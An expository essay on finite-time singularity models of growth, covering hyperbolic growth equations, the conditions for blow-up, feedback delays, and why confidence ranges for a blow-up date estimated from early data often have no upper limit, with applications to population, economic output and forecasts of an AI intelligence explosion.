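# Finite-time singularity models of growth, and whether data can locate the blow-up date

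## Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date

A finite-time singularity is a date at which some quantity in a mathematical model becomes infinite. Most familiar growth models have none. The balance of a savings account at fixed interest, for example, grows without limit but is finite on every date. A singularity arises when growth speeds up enough, as the quantity gets larger, to reach infinity in a finite time. Researchers have fitted curves of this kind to world population, world economic output, materials cracking under load and stock markets before a crash, and more recently to the progress of artificial intelligence. Each fit gives a date at which the curve becomes infinite, called the blow-up date and written t_c in the formulas below. The central question is whether anyone can work out that date using only data from before it.

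### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Suppose three quantities start at 1 and initially grow by 0.1 a year. The linear one keeps adding 0.1 every year. The exponential one grows in proportion to its size, so its growth rate (the speed of increase divided by the current size) stays at 10% a year. The hyperbolic one follows the formula 10/(10 − t), with t in years. Its growth rate also starts at 10% but climbs to 20% at year 5 and 100% at year 9.

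| Year | Linear: 1 + 0.1t | Exponential: exp(0.1t) | Hyperbolic: 10/(10 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 1.80 | 2.23 | 5.00 |
| 9 | 1.90 | 2.46 | 10.0 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.72 | no finite value |

Over the first two years the columns differ by a few hundredths. The hyperbolic quantity takes five of its ten years to double once, then passes every finite level above 100 in the last tenth of a year. To distinguish this from exponential growth, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) repeats the economist Robert Solow's quip that claiming a quantity will eventually pass any bound is quite different from claiming it will do so "before Christmas".

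A single equation covers all three columns:

dy/dt = a y^(1+e)

Here y is the quantity, dy/dt is the speed at which it rises, a is a positive constant that sets the pace, and e is the feedback exponent (never the base of natural logarithms). Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, g = a y^e, so e measures how strongly the growth rate responds to y. With e = −1, dy/dt is constant and growth is linear. With e = 0, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. With e = 1, the growth rate is proportional to y, as in the table's last column. Johansen and Sornette (2001) point out in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that any e above 0, however small, is enough for a blow-up. They write δ for the exponent, while Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses r for the full power 1 + e, so his border between exponential and hyperbolic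 growth is at r = 1.

### Solving the equation

The solution takes only a few lines. Bring everything with y in it to one side:

y^(−1−e) dy = a dt

Integrate both sides:

−y^(−e)/e = a t + constant

For positive e, the term y^(−e) shrinks as y grows, and it reaches zero exactly when y is infinite. Call that moment t_c. Since the left side is zero there, the constant must be −a t_c, and therefore

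y^(−e) = e a (t_c − t)

Most of the intuition is in this line. However wild the path of y, the transformed quantity y^(−e) falls along a straight line, and a straight line that falls must hit zero on a definite date. For e = 1 the transformed quantity is just the reciprocal, 1/y. Raising both sides to the power −1/e gives the usual form:

y = C (t_c − t)^(−m), with m = 1/e and C = (e a)^(−m)

The number m is the divergence exponent. When e is 1, m is also 1 and the curve is the simple hyperbola. When e is 2, m is 1/2, and when e is 0.001, m is 1000.

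The original equation does not contain t_c, which depends on the starting value. If y is y0 at time zero, then t_c = 1/(e a y0^e), so two quantities that obey the same law but start at different sizes blow up on different dates. Johansen and Sornette use the standard mathematical term for this, a "movable" singularity.

The growth rate follows by putting the solution back into g = a y^e. Write T for the time to blow-up, t_c − t. Then y^e is 1/(e a T), and

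g = 1/(e T) = m/T, or turned round, T = 1/(e g)

The growth rate g is therefore inversely proportional to the remaining time T, so g doubles when T halves. At year 5 in the table, five years remain and m is 1, which gives the 20% already quoted. A quantity growing at 4% a year has 25 years left if e = 1 and 50 years left if e = 0.5.

### The same result through doublings

Growth can reach infinity in a finite time if each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Ord retells a toy model of this that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, computers do all the work of designing faster computers, and the first doubling of speed takes them two years. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, the model goes through infinitely many doublings in four years.

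In general, let the current doubling take a time D and let each doubling take s times as long as the one before. The number s is the doubling ratio. Then the time to blow-up is

T = D + sD + s²D + … = D/(1 − s), provided that s is below 1

This is the hyperbolic equation again. In the solution above, T is proportional to y^(−e), so each doubling of y multiplies the remaining time by 2^(−e). Every doubling therefore takes the same fraction of the time left, so each takes s = 2^(−e) times as long as the one before. In Solomonoff's example, s = ½, so e = 1.

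A more recent pair of numbers comes from Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. They consider a world in which AI systems do all AI research. For the current doubling they take 4.5 months, an estimate of how fast better software doubles the efficiency of training AI systems, and their central estimates of the returns to research imply e = 0.39. Then s is about 0.76, and D/(1 − s) is about 19 months. Chan and colleagues add up only nine doublings, which take about 17 months and bring the growth rate to more than ten times its starting value. The infinitely many doublings after those nine need less than two months between them. (They too use a letter r, for the ratio of two quantities whose difference is e. At their estimates that ratio is 1.386 while Ord's r would be 1.39, which makes the two very easy to mistake for each other.)

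Even a starting figure such as "doubling every 4.5 months" is ambiguous. It may mean that the next doubling will take 4.5 months, or that the quantity would double in 4.5 months if today's growth rate stayed constant. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates the time to blow-up under both readings for e = 0.39, as an illustration and expressly not a forecast. If the next doubling takes 4.5 months, the blow-up comes after 19.00 months. If the figure describes today's growth rate g, the blow-up comes after T = 1/(e g) = 16.65 months, and the next doubling takes 3.94 months.

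The doubling ratio s matters far more. With D held at 4.5 months, raising s to 0.9 (e of about 0.15) moves the blow-up from 19 months away to 45, and raising it to 0.95 (e of about 0.07) moves it to 90. At s = 1 the doublings never shorten, so the sum has no limit and growth is exponential. The next doubling would take 4.05 months at s = 0.9, 4.28 at s = 0.95 and 4.5 at s = 1. Lengthening it by about a week therefore moves the blow-up from 45 months to 90, and another week removes the blow-up altogether.

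### Why feedback can produce such growth

The growth rate rises with size only if the quantity contributes more than proportionally to its own increase. The usual proposed mechanism is new ideas. Johansen and Sornette describe how people have kept pushing back the limits that food and land place on population, with advances such as tools, farming, fertilisers and vaccines. If the number of new ideas each year is proportional to the population y, and each idea raises the population the land can support by a fixed percentage, then the growth rate is proportional to y. This is the equation with e = 1.

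Ideas affect growth differently from other inputs because many people can use an idea at once. Only one farmer can plough a field at a time, but every farmer who hears of a better plough design can use it. Roodman illustrates the effect with a toy economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling the workers, machines and skills is like adding a second copy of the economy, which doubles output; doubling technology as well doubles it again, to 4. With four times the output to reinvest, each input rises by 4 units in the next generation, from 2 to 6, and output rises from 4 to 36. Output therefore multiplies by 4 in the first generation and by 9 in the second.

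If technology had stayed fixed at 1 under the same rule, output would have doubled every generation (1, 2, 4), which is ordinary exponential growth. When technology also grows, output is the square of the inputs' shared level, and each input increases by an amount proportional to output. In continuous time, this is again the hyperbolic equation, with e = 1 for each input.

In the AI version of this argument, AI systems do the research instead of people. They find improvements that make AI systems better or cheaper to run, which amounts to a larger research workforce for the next round. But good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and if this effect is strong enough, e is zero or negative and growth does not blow up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) states that growth accelerates when each doubling of research effort more than doubles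 the automated labour supply, which is more than enough for the next doubling of effort. Whether the feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns has to be measured.

### What the infinity stands for

Modellers do not expect growth to actually reach infinity. Ord is not sure that anyone who works on these models of AI believes it will; the usual view is that the model will stop matching reality before t_c. Roodman remarks that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues were evidently joking when they predicted in 1960 that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Johansen and Sornette treat singularities as idealisations that mark an approaching change of regime. In AI research, Chan and colleagues expect the limit to come from problems that researchers must solve one after another and from limits on hardware speed. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google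 DeepMind write in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that frictions in finite systems typically bend such a curve into an S shape well before the singularity.

The model can still be useful before then. Ord compares it with exponential growth, which describes the early growth of many populations very well, although none of them grows exponentially forever. The true equation contains an extra term, such as one for overcrowding, that is too small to notice at first but later dominates. A hyperbolic model can fail in the same way. Because a hyperbola rises so steeply near its blow-up date, it may hold only for a short time and still describe growth over a very large range of sizes.

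The blow-up date t_c can interest even people who dismiss the infinity itself, because it can also roughly date most of the large finite levels. With the 4.5-month doubling and e = 0.39, the quantity reaches a thousand times its present size after 17.7 months, less than six weeks before the blow-up. The gap widens as e falls. At s = 0.95, the quantity reaches the thousandfold level after 36 months, but the blow-up comes only after 90. Both calculations assume that the model still holds at a thousand times the present size, which its fit to past data cannot guarantee.

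World population is a cautionary example of this last point. According to the dates Johansen and Sornette list, it grew from one billion in 1804 to two billion in 1927 and four billion in 1974. The doublings took 123 and 47 years, a ratio of 0.38. If that ratio had held, population would have reached eight billion in 1992 and blown up in 2003, but it was only six billion in 1999.

### What it means to estimate the date

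So far we have treated e and g as known. In practice, we have to estimate them from measurements that contain errors. The statistical terms for this are easiest to explain with one unknown. Suppose a quantity follows the simple hyperbola, so that m = 1 and g = 1/T, and only T is unknown. An observer measures the growth rate as 10% a year, with a standard error (the typical size of the measurement error) of 2 percentage points.

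The likelihood of a parameter value is the probability of the observed data if that value is the true one. If T is 10 years, the true growth rate is 10%, which matches the measurement. If T is 20 years, the true rate is 5%, and the measurement is two and a half standard errors too high. If the errors are normally distributed, a reading of 10% is about 23 times less probable when T is 20 than when T is 10. This ratio compares the probability of the reading under two values of T, and does not yet give the probability that T is 20.

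Calculating the posterior, the probabilities of the possible values after seeing the data, requires a prior, the probabilities a person gave those values beforehand. Suppose a forecaster allowed only two values, and gave 25% to 10 years and 75% to 20. Multiplying these odds by the ratio of the likelihoods gives a posterior of about 88% for 10 years and 12% for 20. With a standard error of 10 points instead of 2, the same reading would have moved the 25% only to 27%. The posterior would then reflect the prior almost entirely, though it could be mistaken for a finding from the data.

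A confidence interval requires no prior. It comes from a procedure that, over many repeated measurements, would capture the true value in a stated share of cases, usually 95%. For the more precise measurement, the interval is 6.1% to 13.9% growth a year, which puts T between 7.2 and 16.4 years. The interval for T extends further on the late side because T is the reciprocal of the measured growth rate. A credible interval looks similar but is a range that contains a stated share of the posterior. Roodman's fitted model gives a median of 2047 for the year in which world output would become infinite, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. Like most such ranges, this one does not account for the chance that a different model is right.

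The one-parameter case was easy because m was known, but a real fit has to find the exponent and the date together. In T = 1/(e g), recent data give the growth rate g fairly directly, but e can be estimated only from how the growth rate has changed over the whole record, and that change may be slight. When Johansen and Sornette considered fitting the curve directly to their historical series, they found the problem "highly degenerate", with many different solutions fitting almost equally well and errors differing by a few percent at most. These near-ties might be due only to the poor population figures for the ancient world, in which case better measurement would settle the date. But if they come from the shape of the hyperbola itself, even good data would leave the date uncertain until late in the growth.

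## Acceleration that never reaches a singularity

A growth rate can keep rising without ever reaching a singularity. The power law dy/dt = a y^(1+e) gives a blow-up date for any positive e, but other growth rules are superexponential, meaning that they eventually overtake every exponential, and still stay finite on every date. If a quantity follows one of those rules, a fitted hyperbola will still produce a blow-up date, but that date will be meaningless however good the data are.

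### The blow-up condition

Suppose the speed of growth is some function f of the current size, so that dy/dt = f(y). Suppose also that f is positive at every size from the starting value y0 upwards, so that growth never stalls. Climbing from y to y + dy then takes a time dy/f(y). Adding up these times all the way to infinity gives the date of the blow-up, counted from the start:

t_c = ∫ dy/f(y), from y0 to ∞

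The quantity blows up on that date if the integral is finite, and never blows up if it is infinite. Ord calls this the blow-up condition, while Li and colleagues use its older mathematical name, the Osgood condition.

The logarithm, u = log y, makes it easier to see which rules blow up in finite time. It rises at the growth rate g, and y blows up only if u does. For f = a y, the growth rate is constant, so u rises steadily and never reaches infinity. For f = a y log y, the growth rate is a u, so u grows exponentially and y grows as the exponential of an exponential, which is called double-exponential growth. The integral becomes that of 1/(a u), which is (log u)/a and has no upper limit, so there is no blow-up. For f = a y (log y)², the growth rate is a u², so u follows the simple hyperbola and reaches infinity after time 1/(a u0), where u0 is its starting value. For f = a y^(1+e), the integral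 is 1/(e a y0^e), the date already found by solving the equation.

The table shows how many years a quantity takes to reach given multiples of its starting size under each of the four rules. In each case, the quantity starts at 2.718, where the logarithm is 1, and initially grows at 10% a year.

| f(y) | 1,000 times | 1 million times | 10^100 times | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 y | 69.1 | 138 | 2,303 | never |
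| 0.1 y log y | 20.7 | 27.0 | 54.4 | never |
| 0.1 y (log y)² | 8.74 | 9.33 | 9.96 | 10 |
| 0.1 y²/2.718 | 9.99 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10 |

The last two quantities blow up on the same date, but the one with the squared logarithm reaches the thousandfold level more than a year earlier. Ord notes that this rule outgrows every hyperbola but is less "explosive", because less of the growth happens in the final moment.

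The gap between exponential growth and blow-up looks very thin. The rule y log y log(log y) gives a triple exponential without a singularity, and so do further nested logarithms give growth without one. Raising the last factor in any of these products to a power even slightly above 1 produces a singularity. Ord thinks y log y could arise naturally. If y is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log y because they learn a little from each other, their total contribution is proportional to y log y. He reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had already preferred this form, partly because it avoids an infinity in a finite world. But any tendency for ideas to get harder to find could easily push growth out of this narrow gap, and Ord says he would have treated it as a footnote if not for a second argument.

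### Feedback loops take time

In a differential equation, each gain contributes to further growth immediately, whereas real feedback takes time to go round a loop. A microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker picks up each increase in volume about a tenth of a second late, so the volume rises in steps of that length. In AI research, a better training method helps find the next improvement only after someone has trained a model with it, which may take months. Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time, a term borrowed from the study of populations and epidemics.

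Suppose every loop takes a month and increases y by y². If y starts at 1, it grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over the first five months. The number of digits roughly doubles each month, which is double-exponential growth. The corresponding differential equation, dy/dt = y², reaches infinity after one month, when the stepped version has reached 2. Monthly loops cannot produce a blow-up for any choice of f, because only finitely many loops finish by any given date and each adds a finite amount.

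A singularity therefore needs infinitely many loops in a finite time. Write τ_n for the length of the nth loop. Ord's theorem is that y blows up if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The sum τ_1 + τ_2 + τ_3 + … is finite.
2. Over the infinite sequence of loops, y grows without bound.

If the loop durations have an infinite sum, only finitely many loops finish before any given date, so y is still finite then. If y has an upper bound, it stays finite even after infinitely many loops. If the sum is finite and y has no upper bound, all the loops finish by a definite date, and y passes every finite level before then.

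Two of Ord's examples show that easily meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other. In the first, the loops take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 months and so on, and each multiplies y by 2^y. Starting from 1, y has 620 digits after four loops, in just over two months. But the loop times add up to infinity, so y never blows up. In the second, the nth loop takes 1/n^1.01 months and adds only 1/n to y. The loop times add up to about 100.6 months, so there is a singularity. Ten months before it, y has gained only about 231, so an observer would find this process far less alarming than the first.

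The halving example meets both conditions. It goes back to Solomonoff (1985), *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. Each loop doubles computer speed, so the generation time halves along with the doubling time, and the loops take four years in total. According to Ord, the roboticist Hans Moravec later found that much weaker improvement still gives a finite total. If the nth generation of computers is n² times as fast as the first, and the first loop takes two years, the loops add up to about 3.3 years. If it is only n times as fast, the total grows without limit, though slowly, with a hundred generations taking about 10 years and a million taking about 29. Even in the halving case, the four years start only when computers take over the design work. Solomonoff's range for the arrival of self-improving AI was 1991 to 2045.

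The generation time differs from the doubling time. If each monthly loop squares y, the average doubling time halves every month and tends to zero. But each loop also contains twice as many doublings as the last, so the doublings in each loop still take a month in total. The doubling ratio s, which was constant in the hyperbolic case, rises gradually towards 1.

### A minimum loop time

If loops can never be shorter than some fixed length, the first condition fails and the singularity disappears. Suppose Solomonoff's loops cannot take less than a month. The first five take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and 1.5 months, by which point speed has risen 32-fold. After that, speed doubles every month, so growth is exponential again, by a factor of 4,096 a year.

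Once the loop reaches its minimum length, growth depends on how much each loop contributes. Growth is linear if each loop adds a fixed amount and exponential if it adds a fixed proportion. If the proportion keeps rising, as in the example with y², growth stays superexponential without a blow-up. Ord finds the fixed proportion quite plausible for AI. He expects growth to speed up while automation shortens the loop, then settle at a fast exponential rate, and finally level off.

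He thinks a minimum is very likely because the loops in AI research run on such different timescales. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades, while designing a better way to train a model takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the software that surrounds it in seconds, but the gains probably run out quickly if the model inside stays the same.

Li and colleagues reach a similar result in October 2026 by putting a delay into the differential equation. In their model, new ideas start to add to the research workforce only after a deployment time τ:

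dy/dt = a y(t)^(1−β) y(t − τ)^λ

Here λ measures the returns to extra research labour and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. With no delay, the equation reduces to the usual one with e = λ − β. To see what the delay does, let z = y^β. The factors that depend on the present size then cancel, which leaves

dz/dt = a β z(t − τ)^(λ/β)

The right-hand side depends only on values of z that are at least τ old. Over the first interval of length τ, those values are already known and finite, so z can rise only by a finite amount. The same is then true of the next interval, and of every one after it. So any fixed delay, however short, removes the blow-up for every value of λ and β.

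When λ is larger than β, y never becomes infinite but still grows extremely fast. In the long run, log y grows by a factor of λ/β during each delay, so y grows double-exponentially. Chan and colleagues' estimates give λ/β = 1.386. At that ratio, log y doubles about every 6.4 months if the delay is three months, and about every two days if the delay is one day.

Li and colleagues point out that the proof does not cover a system that also has instantaneous feedback. If part of the feedback were immediate and strong enough to produce a blow-up by itself, delaying the rest would not prevent one. The disagreement is then about engineering, specifically whether the fastest feedback loops can sustain growth by themselves or, as Ord expects, soon run out of things to improve.

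### Infinities that come from the measure

Some quantities can reach infinity without anything strange happening in the world. Suppose a machine fails at 10% of its tasks, and its failure rate falls by one percentage point a year. It fails once in 10 tasks now, once in 20 at year 5, once in 100 at year 9 and once in 1,000 at year 9.9. After t years, the average number of tasks between failures is 100/(10 − t), a hyperbola that blows up at year 10 because the machine stops making mistakes then.

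Ord gives the engineers' version of this measure, the mean time between failures, as an example of what physicists call a coordinate singularity. The first mathematical description of a black hole, in 1916, had an infinity at its outer boundary, and physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from their choice of coordinates.

Ord warns that the time horizon behaves in a similar way. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. If a model has a constant chance of a fatal mistake in each hour of work, its 50% time horizon is 0.69 times its mean time between failures, so if one becomes infinite, the other does too. Ord takes an infinite horizon to mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but a model that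 succeeded at 60% of tasks of every length could also have an infinite 50% horizon and would still fail often. A model with an infinite horizon might also lack abilities that the test does not cover, such as learning continually from experience.

If y becomes infinite on some date, log y becomes infinite on the same date, so taking logarithms does not remove a singularity. But it can change whether growth counts as superexponential, because double-exponential growth in y is ordinary exponential growth in log y. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, but Elo is the logarithm of a measure of playing strength on which the same progress is exponential. A blow-up date therefore depends less on the choice of scale than the label "superexponential" does, provided that both scales are unbounded. Percentages are bounded, which is why the failure rate in the machine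 example reaches zero instead of blowing up.

Changing the measurement scale cannot make an infinite population possible, because it would still require infinitely many people. A hyperbola fitted to population must therefore fail before its blow-up date.

### What a finite record can show

Ord's conclusion includes an example in which some measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the growth rate goes on rising by 10 points a month, the measure y follows exp(0.05 t²), which never blows up. A hyperbola fitted to any two successive readings still gives a blow-up date, but that date moves two months later with each month that passes. In a hyperbola the growth rate is g = m/T, so 1/g falls along a straight line and reaches zero at the blow-up date. The first two readings give 1/g values of 10 and 5, which puts the blow-up at month 3, but the growth rate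 at month 3 is only 30%. The line through the second and third readings reaches zero at month 5, and if the fourth reading is 40%, the line through the third and fourth reaches zero at month 7.

Exact readings over three months are enough to rule out the hyperbola here. The double exponential in the table is harder to tell from a hyperbola. At the start its growth rate is 10%, and a 1% increase in y raises that rate by 1%, as it would in a hyperbola with e = 1. The formula T = 1/(e g) therefore puts the blow-up 10 years ahead. Ten years later the growth rate is 27%, but the apparent e has fallen to 0.37, so the formula still puts the blow-up 10 years ahead, as it does at every date. To notice the mistake, an observer would have to measure how e is changing, which takes better data than measuring e itself.

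Ord concludes that, once we go beyond power laws, measuring a process's returns over a finite period cannot show whether it "will explode or not". This is mathematically correct. Any record of growth up to some size Y is consistent with f(y) being proportional to y² beyond Y, and equally with it being proportional to y. The integral is finite in the first case and infinite in the second. The same problem affects results that need only a lower bound on growth. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) shows that if dy/dt always stays at or above a y^(1+e), for some positive e, the quantity must blow up no later than 1/(e a y0^e), but this bound has to hold even at sizes that nobody has observed.

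Taken alone, though, this argument would also count against extrapolating exponential growth, since no finite record can show that it will continue. Forecasters often extrapolate exponentials anyway, because they have some reason to expect the same growth rule to hold for a while longer. Ord's wording allows for this. He says local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion "without strong assumptions about the functional form", and he still counts a measured e above zero as limited evidence for one. He would also look at how e has been changing, and at how quickly and how far the generation time can fall.

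The speed of growth is a poor substitute for any of these. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models self-improvement with delayed feedback to determine when the feedback becomes self-sustaining. In its simplest version, more research strengthens both the feedback and the opposing effect of harder problems, so it does not change which is stronger. In that version, rapid progress is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that the feedback sustains itself.

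### Ceilings and the useful range of a model

The defence that a hyperbolic model needs to hold only over a useful range is stronger or weaker depending on what eventually stops the growth. For example, the simple hyperbola that starts at 1 and blows up at year 10 gains a ceiling of 1,000 if its equation becomes dy/dt = 0.1 y² (1 − y/1000). The extra factor is close to 1 while y is small, and it stops growth as y approaches 1,000. With this ceiling, y is about 184 at year 10 and passes 500 about 18 days later. The original hyperbola's blow-up date is therefore an excellent estimate of when the steep rise happens, even though y never becomes infinite.

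In AI, the physical limits of computing could set the ceiling, but Ord lists several limits that could apply much sooner, such as the best performance that silicon chips or neural networks allow, or a lack of training data for some skills. Speed may also be limited. A maximum growth rate turns the curve into an exponential, and a maximum absolute speed turns it into a straight line.

A minimum loop time can throw the forecast off more than a high ceiling can. Without a minimum, Solomonoff's computers become 1,024 times as fast in just under 4 years. With a minimum of one month they take about 4.3 years, so the blow-up date is still a good guide, but with a minimum of one year they take 11 years. Both minimums remove the singularity, but neither changes the length of the first two loops, which together take three years. A forecaster with three years of perfect data on loop times therefore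 couldn't tell whether the thousandfold level was one year away or eight.

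## Why the date trades off against the exponent

Even if growth follows a hyperbola, with no minimum loop time and no ceiling, the blow-up date is hard to estimate from early data, because a later date combined with a larger divergence exponent m gives almost the same curve.

A record shows the growth rate most clearly. For a hyperbola, the growth rate is g = m/T, where m is the exponent and T is the time left before the blow-up. A quantity growing at 10% a year might therefore have m = 1 and 10 years left, m = 5 and 50 years left, or m = 100 and 1,000 years left. A year later, its growth rate would be 11.1% in the first case, 10.2% in the second and 10.01% in the third. The three dates can be told apart only by these small changes in the growth rate.

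### The exponential as a limiting case

From here on, time is counted from the middle of the record, so t = 0 there and T is the time from there to the blow-up. Relative to its value at that point, the hyperbola is

y(t)/y(0) = (1 − t/T)^(−m)

Now make m and T larger together while holding g = m/T fixed. Writing gT for m,

(1 − t/T)^(−gT) → exp(gt) as T → ∞

This is the same limit that turns compound interest into continuous growth as the compounding intervals shrink. With g = 1.85 a year, for example, the quantity multiplies by 7.88 over the next year if T is 5 years, by 7.02 if T is 10 and by 6.42 if T is 100. Exponential growth at the same rate multiplies it by 6.36.

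Taking logarithms shows what separates the curves:

log y(t) − log y(0) = g t + g t²/(2T) + g t³/(3T²) + …

The first term is the exponential, and all the others shrink as T grows. The exponential is therefore the limit of the hyperbolic family as the blow-up date goes to infinity and the feedback exponent e = 1/m goes to zero. If noise hides the t² term, the data cannot exclude the exponential or very late blow-up dates.

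### Fixing the exponent or estimating it

Consider 15 evenly spaced readings, taken over three years, of a quantity whose growth rate at mid-record is 1.85 a year. At that rate it doubles about every four and a half months. The error in the logarithm of each reading has a standard deviation σ of 0.5, so a typical reading is wrong by a factor of about 1.6. The true blow-up comes 5 years after mid-record, or 3.5 years after the last reading, so m is 1.85 × 5 = 9.25.

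These readings determine g with a standard error of about 0.14. If a forecaster fixes m in advance, the date follows from T = m/g. With m = 5, the 95% range for T is 2.4 to 3.2 years. With m = 9.25 it is 4.4 to 5.9 years, and with m = 20 it is 9.4 to 12.7. The three ranges do not overlap, although they come from the same data, because the date depends on the assumed m and each narrow range reflects only the error in g.

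If m is unknown, a second measurement has to take its place. This is the curvature k, the rate at which the growth rate itself changes. As T falls by one year each year, g = m/T rises at the rate

k = m/T² = g/T, which gives T = g/k and m = g²/k

The blow-up date is now a ratio with the curvature, k, in the denominator. In the example, k = 1.85/5 = 0.37, so the growth rate rises by 0.37 per year each year. An exponential has k = 0, so the ratio is undefined and there is no blow-up date.

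### How large the error is

Over a short record the hyperbola is close to a parabola in log y:

log y ≈ constant + g t + k t²/2

At either end of a record of length W, the curve stands kW²/8 above the straight line that touches it in the middle. In the example this bend is 0.42, less than the typical error of a single reading. Averaging over n readings reduces the effect of noise in proportion to √n, while lengthening the record increases the bend in proportion to W². For many evenly spaced readings, least squares gives

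standard error of k ≈ 26.8 σ/(√n W²)

The factor is 12√5, or about 26.8, but it falls to 23.6 with only 15 readings, two of them at the ends of the record. To check the example directly, we can calculate the standard error of k, which is 2σ/√S, where S is the sum of the squared deviations of t² from its average. For these 15 dates S is 8.70, so the standard error is 1/2.95, or 0.34.

Suppose the readings happen to give the true values of g and k. The estimated curvature is then 0.37 with a standard error of 0.34, and its 95% range runs from −0.29 to 1.03. The upper end gives T = 1.85/1.03, or about 1.8 years, which is three or four months after the last reading. The 95% range for the blow-up date therefore starts at about 1.8 years and has no upper limit, because the curvature range includes zero, where growth is exponential and never blows up.

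More readings would help slowly. If their errors were independent, it would take about 60 of them over the same three years, each as noisy as before, to give the date any finite upper limit. If the measuring method drifted and raised both ends of the record relative to the middle, the drift would look like curvature, and more readings with the same drift would not average it away.

To see how the error depends on the distance to the blow-up, note that a small error in k changes T = g/k by g/k², or T²/g, times that error. So

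standard error of T ≈ 26.8 σ T²/(g √n W²)

This holds when T is much longer than W and the error in k is small compared with k. For a given growth rate, doubling T quadruples the error in the date. Offsetting this takes 16 times as many readings or a record twice as long. For an observer earlier on the same hyperbola, the error grows as T³ instead of T², because the growth rate is also lower there.

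Moving closer to the blow-up reverses this. If the observer waits two and a half years and then uses the latest three years of readings, again 15 with σ = 0.5, mid-record is 2.5 years before the blow-up. By then g has doubled to 3.7 and k has quadrupled to 1.48. The standard error of k is still 0.34, so the curvature is more than four standard errors from zero. The formula for ratios below gives a range of 1.7 to 4.6 years for the time from mid-record to the blow-up. The parabola is a poor approximation this close to the blow-up, and fitting the full hyperbola narrows the range to between 2.0 and 3.6 years.

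This improvement comes from a record that runs until one year before the blow-up, by which time the quantity has grown about 108,000-fold since the end of the earlier record. If a ceiling or a minimum loop time takes effect during that growth, the observer never gets the better data.

### Confidence ranges for a ratio

A 95% range for T = g/k has to allow for errors in both numbers. The statistician Edgar Fieller found the standard solution, which amounts to testing every candidate date in turn. If the true value is T, then g − Tk should be zero apart from measurement error. When the errors in g and k are independent, as they are with evenly spaced readings, the range consists of every T for which

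(g − Tk)² ≤ 1.96² × (s_g² + T² s_k²)

where s_g and s_k are the standard errors of g and k. In the first example, a T of 1 year puts g − Tk about four standard errors from zero, so the test rejects it. A T of 20 years gives a discrepancy of only 0.8 standard errors, and 1,000 years gives 1.09. However late the date, the discrepancy never exceeds k/s_k, which is also 1.09. The test therefore rejects no late date at all.

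Von Luxburg and Franz (2007) illustrate this with a diagram in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*. The estimate is a point with k on the horizontal axis and g on the vertical, so the line from the origin to the point has slope g/k, which is T. An ellipse around the point represents the measurement errors, and the confidence set contains the slopes of all lines through the origin that meet the ellipse. If the ellipse stays clear of the vertical axis, the set is a finite range. If it crosses that axis, the lines include the vertical one, whose slope is infinite, so the set has no upper limit. If the ellipse contains the origin, even the growth is in doubt, and every value of T is allowed.

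The ellipse in the first example crosses the vertical axis without containing the origin, so Fieller's set has two pieces, T above 1.76 years and T below −6.25 years. A negative T corresponds to negative curvature, meaning that growth is slowing. In terms of 1/T, the two pieces form a single range from −0.16 to 0.57, which includes zero, the value for exponential growth.

Many researchers instead use the delta method, which Franz (2007) calls the Taylor method in *Ratios*. It replaces the ratio with a straight-line approximation near the estimate and reports the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. In the example, this gives 5 years plus or minus 9, which appears to rule out any blow-up more than 14 years away. Applied to 1/T, the same method gives a range from −0.16 to 0.56, which does not rule out any of those later dates. The 14-year limit therefore comes from working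 with T. Franz finds that the method is a very good approximation when the denominator is known precisely, but fails when the denominator is close to zero.

### Why a valid range must sometimes be infinite

No other formula can guarantee a finite range for the blow-up date. Gleser and Hwang (1987), in *The Nonexistence of 100(1 − α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter in Errors-in-Variables and Related Models*, proved that for certain problems no confidence interval can have both a positive confidence level and a finite expected length. One such problem is inverse regression, which estimates where a fitted line reaches a given height. Dufour (1997), in *Some Impossibility Theorems in Econometrics with Applications to Structural and Dynamic Models*, extended the result to a wider class that includes ratios of two regression coefficients, such as T = g/k.

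A method that always produces a finite range for the date cannot guarantee its stated coverage. Suppose we apply such a method many times to noisy readings from an exponential, and 99% of the ranges end within 10,000 years. Then suppose the readings come instead from a hyperbola with the same growth rate that blows up in a million years. Over three years the two curves differ by only a few parts in a million, so about 99% of the ranges still end within 10,000 years and miss the true date. A method that claims 95% coverage therefore has at most about 1% here, and its coverage approaches zero for even later dates.

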